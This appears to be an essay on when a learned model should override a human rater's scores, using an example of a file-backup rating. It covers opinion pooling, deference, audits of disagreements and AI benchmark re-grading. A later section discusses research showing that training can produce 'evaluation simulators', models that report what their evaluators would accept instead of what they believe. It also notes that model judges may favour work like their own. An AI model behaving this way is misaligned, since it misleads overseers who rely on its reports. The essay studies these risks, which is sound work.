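Suppose Ana doubts the backup because she remembers an outage in the backup service. Before considering the log or her memory, the odds of a backup are even. The log favours a backup 19 to 1, which gives the learner its credence of 0.95. Ana's memory counts 9 to 1 against, which gives her credence of 0.1. If the two go wrong independently of each other, we can multiply the odds:

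1/1 × 19/1 × 1/9 = 19/9

The pooled probability of a backup is therefore 19/28, or about 0.68. Ana's rule gives a score of 5 × 19/28 − 4 ≈ −0.61. The learner gave +0.75 when it replaced her credence with its own, so leaving out her memory changed mild disapproval into approval.

Ana's memory amounts to the independent second check that the learner had reason to run, and she has already made it.

If the pooled probability is right, replacing Ana's rating of −3.5 with the learner's +0.75 still lowers the expected squared error from about 13.8 to 7.3, even though Ana was right to disapprove and the learner was wrong to approve. The pooled score has a lower expected squared error than either, at about 5.5.

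Easwaran and colleagues defend this way of combining opinions, which they call Upco, short for "updating on the credences of others". If one person has a credence of p and another of q, both should move to

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

The more obvious method is to average the two credences, which would give 0.525 here. They object that an average can never be more extreme than the opinions that went into it. If Ana had remembered seeing the backup finish and put the probability of that at 0.9, averaging would lower the learner's credence from 0.95 to 0.925. Multiplying the odds would raise it to 0.994, which seems right because she and the learner would have independent reasons for believing the backup finished.

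They offer the formula as a shortcut, not a rule for every case, and adapt it for people who share background knowledge. Suppose Ana and the learner both know that four in five files on this machine have a backup, and both took this into account in reaching their credences of 0.1 and 0.95. Multiplying their odds would count that fact twice, so the learner has to divide by the shared odds of 4 to 1. That leaves odds of 19/36, which give a probability of 0.35 and a score of −2.27. The two credences are the same as before, but Ana's evidence is now much stronger than the learner's, because it moved her from 0.8 down to 0.1.

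### When both sources trace back to one status page

The multiplication is also valid only if errors in the log and errors in Ana's memory are independent. They would not be independent if the log entry were an automatic copy of the backup provider's status page and Ana remembered the outage because she had read about it there.

If the page first reported an outage and later reported that all backups had completed, and Ana saw only the earlier version, then her memory adds nothing to the log, because the provider already knew about the outage when it posted the update. The learner should stay at 0.95, and +0.75 is the right score after all. But if the log copied an early version and Ana saw a later one that reported the outage, her information replaces the log's. The learner should then move to 0.1 and leave her score of −3.5 unchanged. It shouldn't multiply in either case. If it can't tell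 who saw the later version and thinks the two equally likely, its credence should be 0.525, the average of 0.95 and 0.1, even though that average was wrong for independent sources. The score is then about −1.4.

Double counting is easier to miss when people agree. If Ana had read the version recorded in the log and also arrived at 0.95, multiplying the odds would give 0.997, although the only evidence would still be one web page.

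The learner often won't know how the sources are related, which is an argument for ignoring the rater. De Oliveira and colleagues consider someone who knows how reliable each source is but not how the sources' errors are correlated. They prove that, with two possible states and two possible actions, the strategy with the best guaranteed result is to use the best single source and ignore the rest.

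Suppose the agent either clears out a file, worth +1 if the file has a backup and −4 if it doesn't, or leaves it alone, worth 0. If a file is equally likely to have a backup or not, following the log alone gains an average of 0.375 per file, regardless of how the log's errors relate to Ana's. Clearing out files only when the log and Ana's memory both favour a backup gains about 0.42 if their errors are independent, but only 0.325 in the worst case, where Ana's false alarms all concern files the log was right about and she never catches one of its mistakes.

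This is a good reason to be cautious about pooling, but only weakly supports throwing ratings away. The result assumes that the learner knows nothing about how the sources are related and cares only about the worst case. A learner could often find out something about how they are related, for example by checking whether the log entry was copied from a status page. The result also covers only choices between two actions. When there are more, as with a score that can take many values, the paper finds that the strategy with the best guarantee typically uses several sources.

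### The rating as part of the learner's evidence

Bayesians treat degrees of belief as probabilities, and they usually accept that one should base them on all the evidence one has. Schurz states this principle in *The requirement of total evidence*. The learner has Ana's rating, so the rating is part of its evidence. In *Pooling, Products, and Priors*, Pettigrew and Weisberg describe the orthodox Bayesian response to learning someone's opinion without hearing the reasons for it, which is to update on the fact that the person holds that opinion, as one would on any other evidence.

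The substitution claim is much less worrying once we count Ana's rating as part of the learner's evidence. The learner still can't do better than the score its evidence supports. But the claim that it replaces Ana's evidence with its own assumes that the two are separate, as they would be if the learner looked only at the log. A learner that corrects her rating to −0.61 uses all its evidence, including the rating, so her memory of the outage affects the result even though she never mentioned it.

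*Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) reports a more exact result of this kind, due to Franz Dietrich. For opinions about objective chances, such as the chance that a backup run on this machine succeeds, combining credences by Upco in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own, even if one hasn't heard that evidence.

After inferring from Ana's rating that her credence is 0.1, the learner still has to estimate how much more likely she is to have that credence if there is no backup than if there is one. If she assumes the worst about every file, she is equally likely to have it either way, and the learner should stay at 0.95. Suppose instead that the learner assigns a 50% chance to her being like this and a 50% chance to her doubt reflecting a memory as reliable as before. Then a credence of 0.1 has a probability of 0.95 if there is no backup and 0.55 if there is one. The odds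 of a backup fall from 19:1 to 11:1, and the score is +0.58.

The learner starts at odds of 19 to 1 that there is a backup, and approval needs odds of at least 4 to 1, so Ana's doubt should turn its approval into disapproval only if it counts for more than 4.75 to 1 against a backup. A vivid memory of an outage could easily count for that much, but a vague unease about computers would not.

### Good's theorem on free evidence

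Schurz justifies using all one's evidence with a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. In the standard theory of rational choice, someone who can get evidence for free before deciding never expects to do worse by getting it. Torsell (2024) points out in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Frank Ramsey had reached the result earlier in an unpublished note, and that Hosiasson had anticipated the argument in 1931.

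Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, explain the proof through taxes. A government that wants the highest total income can impose one tax regime on the whole country or pick the best regime for each state. Picking state by state can't give a lower total, because no state does worse than it would have done under the single regime. In the same way, someone who learns something first can pick the best act for each thing she might learn:

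Σ_p max_a Σ_h Cr(h and p) a(h) ≥ max_a Σ_p Σ_h Cr(h and p) a(h)

Here p ranges over the things she might learn, h over the possible states of the world and a over her options. Cr is her credence, and a(h) is what option a is worth in state h.

Suppose the learner has a credence of 0.95 that a file like Ana's has a backup, and must decide whether the agent should clear it out. Clearing it out has an expected value of 0.75. If the learner first finds out whether Ana remembers an outage, and leaves the file alone if she does, the expected value is 0.855 × 1 − 0.005 × 4 = 0.835. Here 0.855 is the probability that there is a backup and Ana remembers no outage, and 0.005 is the probability that there is no backup and she remembers no outage.

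The theorem applies only to free evidence, meaning evidence that takes no time, money or other resources to get. It therefore supports using a rating the learner already has, but doesn't by itself justify interrupting Ana with questions. It also holds only in expectation, so free evidence can still mislead in a particular case. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion clearly false as it is usually stated and examines what the proof assumes.

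Ahmed and Salow question two of its assumptions. One is that people who learn something know exactly what they have learned. Their counterexample is an unmarked clock with a single hand and sixty possible positions. A glance shows where the hand is only to within one position. Someone can pay 60 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the position is odd, or for the same bet on even, and she may look at the clock before deciding. If the hand is at 53, she can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so she bets on even and loses. Looking leads her to the losing bet whatever the position, so she does better not to look.

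The other assumption is that she maximises expected value. Some theories of rational choice allow people to be more risk-averse than this, and such people may reasonably refuse free evidence because it could move them further from the truth.

A learner is more likely to go wrong by misjudging its evidence. Good assumes that people update correctly, but a learner that counts the same status page twice does not.

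Ahmed and Salow replace Good's principle with a safer one, which is to make one's act depend on the true answer to a question whenever one can do so without loss. This doesn't require anyone to learn the answer. For example, Ana could set the agent to delete a file only if a program has just opened its copy successfully. If the program always works, the expected worth at the learner's credence rises to 0.95, because the agent then never deletes a file that has no copy.

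### When to let another judge decide

Sometimes pooling isn't practical and one person has to decide whether to use another's judgment instead of her own. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) propose that you defer to an expert when you would prefer any decision to be made using the expert's opinions, whatever they turn out to be, rather than your own.

They reject two older principles. Reflection requires you to adopt the expert's opinions once you learn what they are. This is too strong, because you can't follow it if the expert might be unsure of being the expert. New Reflection requires you to adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning that their original opinions are the expert's. This is too weak, as they show with a case where either a or b is true and the expert always gives the true one a probability of only 0.2. Under New Reflection, you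 can count as deferring to this expert even though you know the expert would lose every even bet on the question and you could do better by tossing a coin.

Their own principle is Total Trust. If you learn that the expert's estimate of some quantity is at least t, then your estimate should become at least t, and similarly for "at most". In symbols, with π for your opinions, X for any quantity and E(X) for the expert's estimate of it,

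E_π(X | E(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

They prove that you trust an expert in this sense exactly when you would rather let the expert make every decision for you, and exactly when you expect the expert's estimates to be more accurate than yours on every reasonable measure of accuracy. Ana and the learner each expected their own score to beat the other's because they were comparing two known numbers. Someone deciding whether to defer doesn't yet know what the expert will say, so they can expect the expert's estimate to be more accurate than their own.

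Suppose Ana has not yet remembered the outage and thinks a backup is as likely as not. She knows the learner's credence in a backup will be 0.95 or 0.05, depending on the log. If she learned it was 0.95, she would adopt that credence too. She should let the learner decide whether to clear out the file, because she expects to gain 0.375 that way and nothing by leaving the file alone.

Now Ana remembers the outage. If she learned that the learner's credence was 0.95, hers would rise only to 0.68, so she no longer trusts it in the required sense. Letting it decide has an expected worth of 0.1 × 0.95 × 1 − 0.9 × 0.05 × 4 = −0.085, so she does better to leave the file alone. The log is as reliable as before, but the learner would now be deciding without something she knows. The learner shouldn't simply defer to Ana either, since learning that her credence was 0.1 would lower its own only to 0.68.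 If it takes her memory into account, its credence when the log shows a backup becomes 0.68, the same as hers would be, and she no longer has a reason to keep the decision.

The theory describes what it takes to regard someone as a better judge, but whether they are one has to be tested. It also mostly covers deferring to someone on everything, and Dorst and colleagues acknowledge that most deference is more limited. People defer to a forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas. The link between trust and accuracy holds for a single quantity, so Ana could trust the learner about backups and nothing else. Dorst and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that trusting someone on one question is equivalent to preferring to let them make every decision that depends only on that question.

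### What raters usually know better

The learner should generally defer to Ana about her own purposes. Suppose she kept the file for its editing history, which the backup lacks. Deleting the file might then be worth −2 to her despite the backup. A learner that used her old score of +1 would get this wrong even if it were certain the backup existed, because its mistake would be about her values.

She also tends to know more about the circumstances around the machine. She may know that the backup is on a rented drive that goes back on Friday, or that a client has asked for the original. Even an accurate log can omit these facts.

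Finally, Ana usually knows better than the learner what she meant by a request. If she told the agent to clear up a folder, she may have wanted it to sort the files without deleting any. The learner could use a transcript to correct her if she misremembered her words, but the words may fit either reading. Her low rating is some evidence that she only wanted the files sorted. A learner that treats the rating only as a mistake about backups will miss this evidence.

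De Oliveira and colleagues offer some support for dividing questions this way. In their example, a doctor has to decide on both a Covid drug and a flu drug. Relying on one symptom for both decisions guarantees a payoff of 15 per patient, while using the cough for the Covid drug and the fever for the flu drug guarantees 17, however the symptoms are correlated. The two payoffs add up in their example. Ana's case is less tidy, because how much a copy matters depends on what she wanted the file for. Still, a learner can rely mainly on the log for whether a copy exists and mainly on Ana for whether a copy would do.

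## Testing whether the learner knows more

Relying on the log to say whether a backup exists makes sense only if the log is more reliable than Ana, and that has to be tested. The learner can't test it by checking its own answers against the log. Suppose it goes back over a hundred files where it said there was a backup and Ana said there wasn't, looks each one up in the log, and finds that it was right every time. Its answers came from the log in the first place, so it would have got the same result even if the log had been wrong about thirty of them.

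A less obvious version of this mistake builds up over time. The learner could record an error by Ana each time it overrules her. After twenty corrections, the twenty recorded errors would seem like a good reason to give her doubts less weight, even though nobody has opened the backup drive.

### The independence requirement

Philosophers have discussed this problem as it arises between peers, people who are about equally well informed on a question and equally good at judging it. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), Adam Elga supposes that a person is entitled to favour her own answer whenever she and a peer disagree. After enough disagreements, she could conclude that she was the better judge without ever checking who had been right. Elga finds this absurd and infers that she wasn't entitled to favour her own answer. On his view, she should be as confident that she is right as she would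 have been before thinking the question through, given what she has since learned about the circumstances of the disagreement.

In David Christensen's well-known example, two friends at a restaurant each work out an equal share of the bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. They have been right about equally often in the past. The first friend can't reasonably dismiss the other's answer by arguing that the share is $43, so he must have made a mistake. That would violate Christensen's independence principle, which is that someone judging how far to trust another person's belief about a question shouldn't rely on the reasoning behind her own belief about it. The first friend may still point out that the other is tired, or that she has checked her sum on a calculator.

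By this principle, the learner can't use the log entry for Ana's file to show that she is a poor judge of whether that file has a backup. But it can use the log's track record if someone carried out the last 100 restorations and found that the log matched the drive in 95 of them.

Thomas Kelly and others object that this discards good reasons. If the first friend added up the bill correctly, she has a good reason to believe the answer is $43, while her friend's answer of $45 is based on a mistake in addition. Treating the two answers alike ignores the most important difference between them. Similarly, if the log is accurate and Ana's doubt is only a hunch, the learner has no good reason to move toward her view.

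The best reply is that the principle only limits what the learner can use to assess Ana. The learner can still use the log as evidence that a backup exists, but it can't use the log again as evidence that anyone who doubts the backup is unreliable. Good reasons should also lead to better results, because a learner with an accurate log will turn out to be right in most of its disagreements when somebody tries to restore the files. The drawback is that even a learner that has reasoned perfectly may have to wait for those results before it can act on its reasoning.

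Some disagreements leave nothing independent to appeal to. In another of Elga's examples, two friends disagree about abortion and nearly every related moral question. If one of them sets aside everything they dispute, she has very little left to judge the other by. In contrast, whether a backup exists can be settled by checking the drive. Whether the backup would suit Ana's purposes is a little closer to the abortion case, and the best available check is probably what Ana says after trying to use the copy.

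### Settling disputes by a third route

To test whether the learner knows more, we can take a random sample of the files on which the learner and the rater gave different answers and count how often each was right. The check on who was right must not rely on either one's evidence. For Ana's files, a technician could try to restore each one from the drive without knowing who had said what.

Reading the provider's status page again wouldn't be a third route if the log is a copy of that page. Asking the same learner several times wouldn't be one either. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) looked at problems that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol kept getting wrong. One required the sum of three numbers. In all four attempts, the model correctly found the numbers to be 48, 16 and 128 but then added their reciprocals, so a vote among the attempts would have been unanimous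 for the wrong answer.

Using a different AI model as the judge brings its own problems. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), model judges often changed their verdict on two scientific hypotheses when the researchers swapped the order or asked which was worse instead of which was better. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) addresses the effect of order by asking every question in both orders and counting an answer as correct only if the model is right both times.

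The third route doesn't have to be perfect. If the technician makes a random mistake on one file in twenty, a learner that is right in 90 per cent of disputes will appear to be right in 86 per cent, which slightly understates its accuracy. Relying on the learner's log is a much worse problem, because the learner will then appear to be right every time.

### Why overall accuracy misleads

Comparing how often the learner and Ana are right overall is not enough. Suppose the learner is right about 95 per cent of files and Ana about 90 per cent. How often the learner is right when they disagree also depends on how many of their errors they share, which these figures don't show.

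Take 1,000 yes-or-no questions about backups, on which the learner makes 50 errors and Ana makes 100. If they never err on the same file, they disagree about 150 files and the learner is right about 100 of them, or 67 per cent. If they share 40 errors, only 10 of the learner's errors and 60 of Ana's lead to disputes. The learner is then right in 60 disputes out of 70, or 86 per cent. With *s* shared errors, the proportion is

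(100 − s) / (150 − 2s)

The last column of the table gives the result of Ana's rule, 5p − 4, with this proportion as p, the probability of a backup. This assumes that the learner is right as often in disputes where it answers "backup" as in those where it answers "no backup".

| Shared errors | Disputes | Learner right | Proportion | Score for a disputed deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 100 | 67% | −0.67 |
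| 5 | 140 | 95 | 68% | −0.61 |
| 25 | 100 | 75 | 75% | −0.25 |
| 40 | 70 | 60 | 86% | +0.29 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 100% | +1 |

In every row, the learner is 95 per cent accurate and Ana is 90 per cent accurate. Yet Ana's rule favours disapproval in the first three rows and approval in the last two. The proportion passes 0.8 only when the learner shares at least 34 of its 50 errors with her.

Five shared errors is the number we would expect if Ana and the learner erred independently, since Ana errs on a tenth of all files and so would err on about five of the 50 that the learner gets wrong. The resulting 68 per cent is the same 19/28 that came from multiplying the odds of the log and Ana's memory. That calculation had to assume independence, but an audit of disputes measures the proportion directly, whether or not the errors are independent.

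Sharing errors with Ana makes the learner look better, because shared errors never become disputes and so are never counted. Forty of them would be hidden among the 930 files on which the two agree. A careful audit therefore checks some of the agreements as well. A random sample of 100 agreements would turn up about four errors.

The table also shows that a learner can be calibrated overall and still be overconfident when the rater disagrees with it. A judge is calibrated if the claims it makes with 90 per cent confidence are true about 90 per cent of the time, and similarly for other levels. A learner with 95 per cent confidence in each of its 1,000 answers would be perfectly calibrated in every row. In the first row, however, it would be right in only 67 per cent of the cases where Ana disagreed, so its confidence would be much too high once it learned that she disagreed.

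### How many disputes to settle

A small audit can be right by luck. Suppose a technician settles 50 disputes and the learner turns out to be right in 45. The observed proportion is 0.9, comfortably above Ana's threshold of 0.8, but the true proportion could be lower. A standard estimate of how much lower is the bottom of Wilson's 95 per cent interval. For an observed proportion q in n disputes, with z = 1.96, it is

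[q + z²/2n − z√(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 45 successes out of 50 this gives 0.79, just below the threshold. The same success rate in a larger sample, 90 out of 100, gives 0.83, which is above it.

A learner with an observed rate of 86 per cent needs more disputes, because its rate is closer to 0.8. Settling all 70 disputes in the example would give a lower bound of only 0.76. Raising the bound to 0.8 would take about 190 disputes, which at the same rate of disagreement means collecting ratings on about 2,700 files. If Ana is the doubter in only half the disputes, about twice as many files would be needed.

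Ana's rule doesn't require this much caution. It depends only on the probability of a backup, and someone who began with no opinion about the learner's record could reasonably put that at 0.88 after seeing 45 successes in 50, which is enough for approval. Requiring a high lower bound makes more sense before adopting a policy of correcting thousands of ratings, because a lucky sample would then lead to the same mistake many times.

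An average over many disputes can also hide a group that the learner usually loses. Suppose it wins 86 of 100 disputes: 81 of the 85 about whether a copy exists, but only 5 of the 15 about whether the copy would do. The overall record would justify correcting Ana on both questions, but the separate records would justify it only on the first. Whoever runs the audit should choose the groups in advance, because anyone who has seen the results can easily find a grouping that favors the learner.

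### Testing whether the rater adds anything

The learner may still need Ana's ratings even if it wins most disputes. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) presents a test for whether human judgments contain information that a model lacks. Rohan Alur and colleagues pair cases that have the same model inputs, then swap the human predictions within randomly chosen pairs. Swapping should make no systematic difference to accuracy if the people use only the information in those inputs, so if the original predictions are clearly more accurate than the swapped ones, the people are using other information.

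They applied it to emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. The doctors' decisions seemed to contain information missing from a standard screening score, although the score was arguably more accurate than the doctors. So a hospital that compared only accuracy might drop the doctors' judgment and lose useful information.

A version for Ana would use pairs of files with identical log entries, where a technician has found one file on the drive but not the other. The learner can't tell the two apart. If Ana can't either, she should be more doubtful about the missing file in about half the pairs. Suppose she is more doubtful about it in 16 of 20 pairs. The chance of doing at least that well by guessing is about 0.6 per cent, so she very probably knows something that isn't in the log.

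This test needs many files when the log is good. If one file in twenty with a "completed" entry has no backup, a technician would have to try restoring about 400 such files to find 20 without backups. But the test can detect useful knowledge in a rater who loses most of her disputes with the learner, which counting the disputes alone can't do.

### Audits of human answers

Researchers have done something similar with the test sets they use to measure AI systems. These sets contain questions or images with answers that people have supplied, and when a model's answer differs from the supplied one, either could be wrong.

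Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller (2021) audited ten widely used test sets. Their algorithm used a model's predictions to flag suspicious labels, which crowd workers then checked. They estimated that an average of at least 3.3 per cent of the labels across the test sets were wrong. But the workers confirmed only about half of the suspected errors, so a learner that changed every label it found suspicious would often have replaced a good one.

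Recent models do much better in fields where answers are easy to check. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro found a few errors when asked to review the problems and official solutions from the 2025 International Physics Olympiad. The researchers confirmed the errors, which nobody seemed to have pointed out publicly before.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists, along with their solutions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to get several wrong. The team went back to the physicists, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. Every corrected solution matched the model's answer, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

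These physicists could redo the calculation, so they didn't have to take either answer on trust. However, the model's answer prompted them to look again, so they knew about the disagreement when they did. If a physicist and the model had made the same mistake, the grading would have counted the model's answer as correct. Some contributors had used AI tools on their solutions, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

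The one problem that Astra failed is also relevant to Ana. It asked for an equation that would produce a given curve, and the person who set it had started from the equation. Chandra and colleagues note that such a problem gives its creator information that the agent doesn't have. The model could outcalculate the experts but still missed the answer that one of them had known from the start. (With no web access, it also wrongly dismissed two other problems as impossible to solve, so a model's complaint about a question isn't always justified.)

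Ansari and colleagues ran the largest of these physics audits. They took 502 questions from four benchmarks and selected the 250 on which the original grading had rejected GPT-5.6-Sol's answers. Physics PhD students then decided what had gone wrong in each case.

| Source of the rejection | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty question or reference answer | 143 | 57.2% |
| Grader rejected a correct answer | 95 | 38.0% |
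| Model made a mistake | 12 | 4.8% |

Of the 143 faulty items, only those with a wrong reference answer show that the model knew better than the person who wrote the answer. One such solution had the right algebra but an error in the final arithmetic, giving −√2 where the model correctly gave 2 − √2. Other items had no single right answer, such as a question that asked for an electron's time of flight without giving any distances or times. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the model knew better in 95 per cent of the disputes.

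Many of the grading errors had little to do with physics. One automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as √6P/18, which is equal. The grader failed to recognise that the two answers agreed, so the model doesn't deserve credit for winning a dispute. A learner could make the same error with Ana if it read her low score as disagreement about a backup when she was using the scale differently.

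The reviewers weren't fully independent of AI either. For each of the 250 questions, they saw the model's response and a preliminary review written by an AI. Anyone who read the AI's review first may have been more inclined to side with the model. Two reviewers looked at the same question in 196 cases and gave it the same label in 140 of them. A third review settled the rest.

For two other benchmarks, the procedure was closer to what the independence principle recommends. The reviewers were specialists who had to outline their own approach to a problem before reading the reference solution. The official solutions for one of the two, CritPt, weren't available, so the reviewers derived their own. Reviewers could use AI tools but had to verify the results themselves. They checked every question in their sample, even when the model's answer had matched, so they could catch shared errors. They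 found faults in 30 of the 50 questions on one benchmark and 21 of the 56 on the other, and attributed only seven errors to the model.

When a current model contradicts a human's answer to a closed question with a checkable answer, the model is often right. This supports letting a learner correct Ana on whether two folders contain identical files. It is weaker support for correcting her on facts the learner can't work out, such as whether a drive failed last week.

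### Where models judge worse

The results differ when the question is which piece of work is better. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could pick the research proposals that experienced AI safety researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored each group of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The test uses only judgments that a researcher made with strong confidence after discussion, and only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92 pairs.

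The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers. Because there were so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, and nearly all the scores were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing. GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, even though it did so well in the physics audit.

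In this test, the human preference counts as the right answer, so the bias is the opposite of that in a learner that grades itself. A model with better judgment than the researchers would lose marks whenever that judgment led it to disagree with them. A real third route would be to carry out both projects and see which one taught people more.

Even so, the model is unlikely to have been right in most of its disagreements with the labels. If one proposal in each pair really is better and everyone's errors are independent, researchers and labels that are each right 87 per cent of the time will agree about 77 per cent of the time. On the same assumptions, a model that agrees with those labels 60 per cent of the time is right about 64 per cent of the time overall, but in only about a fifth of its disagreements with the labels. The independence assumption may well be false, because researchers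 in one field can follow the same fashion or share a blind spot, and in that case the model could be right more often.

The researchers' own judgments weren't very stable. Their estimated agreement was only 53 per cent before discussion, and rose to 68 per cent for strongly held judgments afterwards. Some disagreements were about how well a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread a proposal. A learner that accepted the early scores uncorrected would have learned partly from misreadings.

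Epoch AI, a research organisation, has compared models with its own staff. In Hong, Burnham and Bye's *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), the two best models scored 65 per cent on average on tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong then tested six models, including newer ones, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

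A model used to settle disputes might also favour work like its own. If the learner is built on the same model as the agent that deleted Ana's file, it could rate the deletion highly for reasons unrelated to the backup. Hiding who did what may reduce this bias, but won't remove it if the model favours work in its own style.

### Honest answers and true answers

A learner's judgment would be much easier to use if one could ask the learner whether it knew better than the rater and rely on the reply. Friedl and colleagues distinguish two properties that such a reply might have. An answer is truthful if what it states is true, and honest if it gives the possibility that the system considers most likely, given what it has observed.

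Their example is a football referee who relies on linesmen to judge whether a player is offside. If the linesmen are right 99 per cent of the time, a sensible referee follows them and is occasionally wrong, because he lacks information that nobody in his position could have had. Those wrong calls are honest but not truthful. Another referee has perfect linesmen but wrongly believes that someone has bribed them, so he overrules a correct report. His call is also honest but not truthful, although he had all the information he needed and misunderstood it.

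Friedl and colleagues prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide when a system's observations are enough to identify the correct answer and the system is capable enough to model accurately how those observations arise. Under some technical conditions, the system's best guess is always correct above a certain level of capability, so its honest policies are exactly its truthful ones. The proof assumes that the system is never mistaken about what it observes, so it does not cover a learner that misreads its log.

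Ana's learner doesn't meet the first condition. The log lists a backup for 5 per cent of the files that have none, so two files can have the same entry when only one of them is backed up. The learner will therefore sometimes be wrong when it honestly says that her file has a backup, and greater intelligence won't help unless it can also check something other than the log.

This definition of honesty also leaves out the learner's degree of confidence, which Ana needs. A learner that gives a backup a probability of 0.55 and one that gives it 0.95 will both honestly say that there is one, because both consider it more likely than not. Under her rule, the score should be −1.25 for the first probability and +0.75 for the second. A learner that reports its probability is more useful to her, and people can check such reports for calibration, preferably in the cases where she disagrees.

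### Learning to say what the evaluator accepts

In training, developers can reward a learner only for answers they judge to be true. If they could instead reward every true answer and penalise every false one, the learner would do best by answering honestly, since the answer it thinks most likely to be true would also be the one most likely to be rewarded.

Friedl and colleagues distinguish an evaluator's random mistakes from those a system can learn to predict. Random mistakes may leave the incentive for honesty in place. But suppose an evaluator always believes the log, even when the drive is visibly empty. A learner that reports what the evaluator believes will earn more than one that reports the empty drive. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every sufficiently capable system that training produces will be an evaluation simulator, which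 reports what its evaluator would accept rather than what it believes.

Their main theorem covers a case that seems much safer, in which the evaluator makes no mistakes during training. Suppose every log matches its drive during training. An honest learner says what it believes is on the drive, and a simulator says what someone reading the log would conclude. They give identical answers and receive identical rewards, so training favours neither. Afterwards a fault makes the log show completed backups for an empty drive, and both learners can see that the drive is empty. The honest learner says there is no backup, while the simulator says there is.

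The theorem shows only that training may produce a simulator. It applies when the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside training and the training method doesn't favor one system over another when both are equally capable in training. A method that also examined the system's internals could avoid the second condition. Friedl and colleagues suggest research in that direction but don't offer a method that works.

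Suppose the learner now tells Ana that it knows better and that her file has a backup. If it is honest, she learns what it believes, but she still needs to know how often such beliefs are true. If it is an evaluation simulator, she learns what its evaluators would have accepted. If those evaluators trusted logs, the learner will contradict her whenever the log does. If they shared her doubts, it will tend to agree with her, which tells her almost nothing new. Asking whether it is sure won't help her tell whether it is honest or simulating its evaluators, because the same training shaped that answer.

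An audit of disputes is useful because it doesn't depend on why the learner said something. If the learner's claims about backups are true in 90 per cent of the disputes that a technician settles, Ana has a reason to rely on similar claims, even if the learner is only simulating an evaluator with a good log. But the relevant circumstances must be similar too, because Ana can learn very little about a month when the logs fail from disputes in a month when they worked perfectly.

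A better audit would therefore include cases that the original evaluators would probably have got wrong. For instance, a technician could mark some files "completed" in the log without copying them, and let the learner inspect the drive. A learner that reported the missing copies would not be simulating someone who reads only logs. It could still be simulating a more careful evaluator, who would also look at the drive but would miss a corrupted copy. Each such test can rule out particular simulators but not all of them.

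### Learning without human labels

Another approach is to train a system without human judgments of the answers, so that it cannot learn the mistakes in those judgments. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) proposes one such method. A model assigns its own labels to a set of questions, and an algorithm searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each one from all the others. The algorithm also penalises logical inconsistencies, such as labelling two different answers to the same arithmetic problem correct. The model then trains on the labels the search finds.

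This method worked about as well as training on the correct answers for judging whether mathematical solutions are correct and whether statements repeat common misconceptions. For judging which of two responses is more helpful, it worked better than training on crowd workers' labels. These results suggest that a model can have knowledge that ordinary human feedback doesn't bring out and may even cover up.

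But labels can be consistent with each other and still be false. If the provider's status page reports a completed backup for every file on a failed drive, a learner could wrongly label all the files as safe, predict each label from the others, and find no contradiction. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues (2023) raised a related objection to an earlier method, which searched inside a model for a feature that is consistent in the way truth is. They proved that arbitrary features can pass this test. In their experiments, such methods sometimes found another prominent feature of the text, such as the opinion of a character mentioned in it, instead of what the model knew.

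Wen and colleagues could tell that their method had worked because they had correct answers to compare its results with. Anyone using it on questions that people can't answer lacks those answers, so they need to check at least a sample in a way that relies on neither the rater nor the learner, which for backups again means opening the drive.

The method also can't discover an arbitrary personal preference, a limit that matters particularly for ratings. It brings out concepts that are already salient in a model. Wen and colleagues give the example of someone who likes poems to mention the sun. Ana's wish to keep a file for its editing history is another such preference, so the learner would have to get it from her.

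## What happens when the learner is mistaken

A learner that has passed an audit will still be wrong in some of its disagreements with Ana, so it will sometimes raise a score that she was right to keep low. The harm depends on how often this happens and on how later training uses the corrected scores.

### The midpoint rule

Take all the deletions where Ana's credence in a backup is 0.1 and the learner's is 0.95, and let q be the proportion of these files that really have a backup. A score worked out from Ana's rule with a credence of c is 5(1 − c) points too low if there is a backup and 5c points too high if there isn't. Its average squared error is

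q × 25(1 − c)² + (1 − q) × 25c² = 25(c − q)² + 25q(1 − q)

The term 25q(1 − q) doesn't depend on the credence, so Ana and the learner both incur it. They differ only in how far their credences are from q. The correction therefore reduces the error if q is closer to 0.95 than to 0.1, which means above the midpoint:

(0.1 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.525

| Files with a backup | Squared error of Ana's −3.5 | Squared error of the learner's +0.75 | Average worth of deleting |
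|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19.25 | 1.19 | +0.75 |
| 70% | 14.25 | 6.81 | −0.5 |
| 50% | 10.25 | 11.31 | −1.5 |

This is a low bar. A learner that is 95 per cent confident can be right only 53 per cent of the time and still bring the scores closer to the truth, because Ana's credence of 0.1 was even further off. A smaller correction has an even lower bar. Moving her credence to 0.5 would reduce the error whenever more than 30 per cent of the files had a backup. (Under absolute error, raising her credence by any amount helps if more than half of them do.)

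### Smaller errors and worse behaviour

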